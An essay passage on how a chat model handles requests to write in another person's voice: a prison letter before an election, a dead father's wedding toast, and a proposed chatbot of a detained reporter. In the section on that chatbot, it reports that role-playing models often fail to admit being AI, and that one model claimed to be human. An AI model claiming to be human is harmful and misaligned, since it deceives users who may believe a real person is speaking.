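Suppose an impostor has a 50% chance of producing a convincing fake speech unaided. A polished speech from the model raises that to 80%, a draft full of gaps to 60%, and a page of dated quotations to 51%. These figures are invented, but they show why the form of help matters even if the impostor deletes every label.

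Refusing an impostor may achieve little if he can simply go to another model. This is a good reason not to be too strict about plain text, which a competent press officer could write anyway. It is a weaker reason to provide a convincing voice clone, which fewer people can make without help. If every company reasoned this way, none would refuse, and the impostor could get what he wanted from any of them.

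Labels probably help most when the user is honest. The volunteer may believe that the leader agreed because the campaign office told him so. If the model gives him a finished speech, he will pass it on, but a page headed "She has not seen this" may lead him to ask the office whether she has. He would have to rewrite a campaign statement sentence by sentence to turn it into a false speech, which he could hardly do by accident.

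### What to ask, and what not to ask

A chat model should ask only for information it can use. It shouldn't ask a volunteer who carried a letter out of prison, because it can't call that person to check, as an editor could, and the conversation containing the name may stay on the volunteer's phone until the police take it.

| Useful to ask | Better not to ask |
|---|---|
| Who will publish this, and where? | Who carried the letter out, and how? |
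| Can she read it before anyone else does? | When is the next visit, and who is going? |
| Which of these words are already hers? | Which guard, doctor or cellmate helped? |
| Could she be punished if people think she said this? | Did she agree, if agreeing would break a court order? |
| Who else will check it before it goes out? | Can you upload the original? |
| What will you tell the audience about who wrote it? | Where is her family staying? |

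The question about punishment needs only a yes, a no or "I don't know". If the answer is yes, the model should tell the volunteer to speak to her lawyer and shouldn't press for details. An original letter is risky to share because of its handwriting and paper, and because a photograph of it may record the location. The model can't authenticate the original, so a typed copy is enough.

Some volunteers will offer the courier's name without being asked, to make the model believe them. The model should leave the name out of every draft and summary, say that it doesn't need it, and suggest deleting the conversation. Deletion may not be immediate. In 2025, van Kempen and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days after a user deleted them, or longer if the law required it.

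The model should also explain why it is asking. It could say, "I can't confirm that she agreed, so I'm looking for a version that works either way," which is accurate and doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

### A photographed letter, two days before the vote

In this invented conversation, a volunteer writes to a chat model on the Friday evening before a Sunday election. He uploads a photograph of a handwritten page that reads: "I am well. Do not be afraid on Sunday. Go early and take your parents." He says it came from the leader's cell and asks the model to turn it into a 400-word message from her for the party's channel.

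The model replies that it can't tell who wrote the page, and asks who will publish the message and whether she can read it first. He answers that the press office will publish it and that her lawyer's next visit is on Tuesday. The model asks whether she could be punished for the message. He doesn't know, so the model searches and finds no order that bars her from speaking. It tells him that the lawyer should confirm this, since a search can miss an order.

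The model declines to write the 400 words. Instead, it offers a short statement in the press office's name that introduces "a letter we believe is hers", quotes the three sentences exactly, and adds the party's own appeal to vote. At the top, it writes, "Do not publish until her lawyer has confirmed the letter." It also suggests finding the lawyer's number independently and keeping the photograph private.

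The volunteer is annoyed and writes, "She's in a cell and you're helping them keep her quiet." The model answers that the party can publish every word on the page tonight if the lawyer confirms it.

The page has 15 words, so the model would have had to invent the other 385. Even if the letter is genuine, she hasn't approved those words, and she can't correct them before the polls close. The statement keeps everything she wrote. A dishonest volunteer could ignore the line about the lawyer, but he could also have posted the photograph without the model, so the model has added little risk.

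The decision should change if the page tells her supporters to stay at home. A false call to vote does limited damage, but a false call to boycott could lose her party the election, as the forgers of Imran Khan's boycott message presumably hoped. The model should then refuse to prepare anything for publication until someone outside the chat has spoken to the lawyer. It can still help the volunteer warn the press office that an unconfirmed message is going around.

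### A father's toast at a wedding

A woman writes that her father died in April. He had written about half a page of a toast for her wedding. She asks, "Can you write the rest the way he would have? My brother is going to read it."

The model agrees without asking for proof. It asks her to paste in what her father wrote and add a few things he used to say. Then it completes the toast in the first person, leaves his sentences unchanged, and gives her brother an opening line: "Dad wrote the first half of this, and we've imagined the rest."

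If she were lying about the half page, some guests would hear an invented toast at her own wedding. That harm is so small that almost any evidence is enough, including her word. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would accept the next of kin's permission as a minimum even for a chatbot of a dead person. A toast is much more limited than a chatbot, and his children are the ones asking for it.

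The daughter wants his sayings so that she can get the toast right. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, 16 bereaved people cared more that the words felt right than that the facts were correct. One man gave up on a chatbot of his stepfather after one greeting his stepfather would never have used. The daughter will notice such mistakes at once, so she should have the final say over every line.

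Another participant found her own conversation moving but feared that her brother, who was still struggling with the death, could become addicted to such conversations. The model can therefore suggest that the daughter tell her mother about the toast before the wedding. This matters more if the family uses a clone of her late husband's voice, because the mother can't easily walk out when she is seated at the top table.

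Suppose the daughter then adds, "Can he say that he forgave Uncle Ray?" The model should ask whether her father ever said so. The guests will hear the rest of the toast as affection, but Ray may take this line as fact and act on it. If her father never said it, she can tell Ray herself that she hopes he would have forgiven him.

### A daily chatbot of a colleague in detention

An activist writes that the security police took her colleague Samir, a reporter, in August and that nobody outside has spoken to him since. She has six years of messages from him and wants a chatbot that will talk to his followers as Samir every day so they don't forget him. She writes, "He told me once that he'd love this."

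The model declines to play Samir and asks her not to upload the messages. Instead, it offers to prepare a daily post in the campaign's name, with a dated quotation from one of his published articles, the number of days since his arrest, and something readers can do, such as writing to an embassy.

Her argument for the chatbot is good. The police want people to forget Samir, and a daily reminder works against that. But the reminder doesn't have to come from a chatbot pretending to be him. Even if he did say he'd love it, he can't have approved the chatbot's answers in advance. His interrogators could put those answers to him, and he would have to explain opinions that software made up.

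Samir's messages are also a danger because they probably contain the names of his sources, and the chatbot might reveal some of them if the police talked to it for long enough. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a system that impersonated the paper's lead author in live chat, using an archive of his messages, a personality test and an autobiography. He was there to consent, and the team added safeguards for other people's data.

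The activist suggests that the chatbot could tell people it was AI, but it might not do so reliably. Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of neutral replies but in only 36.2% of replies when playing professionals such as a neurosurgeon. In November 2026, Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked a Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde whether it was human. "I am quite human, I assure you," it replied. Most people know that Wilde is dead, but Samir's followers are hoping for news of him, and some would take a reply as a sign that he was alive and had a phone.

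She then asks for a chatbot that only talks about Samir in the third person. That is better, but one man in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* addressed a third-person chatbot as his grandfather and asked it for advice about his life. Samir's followers might do the same, so the model recommends the daily post, which people can't converse with. If she still wants something people can ask questions, it could search his published articles and return a relevant passage with its date, or reply that he hadn't written about the subject.

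The decision would be closer if Samir had left a standing instruction before his arrest. If he had recorded that he wanted a chatbot, and someone he named confirmed this to the operator, the campaign could publish answers he had written himself. It still shouldn't let the software make up new answers while nobody can reach him.
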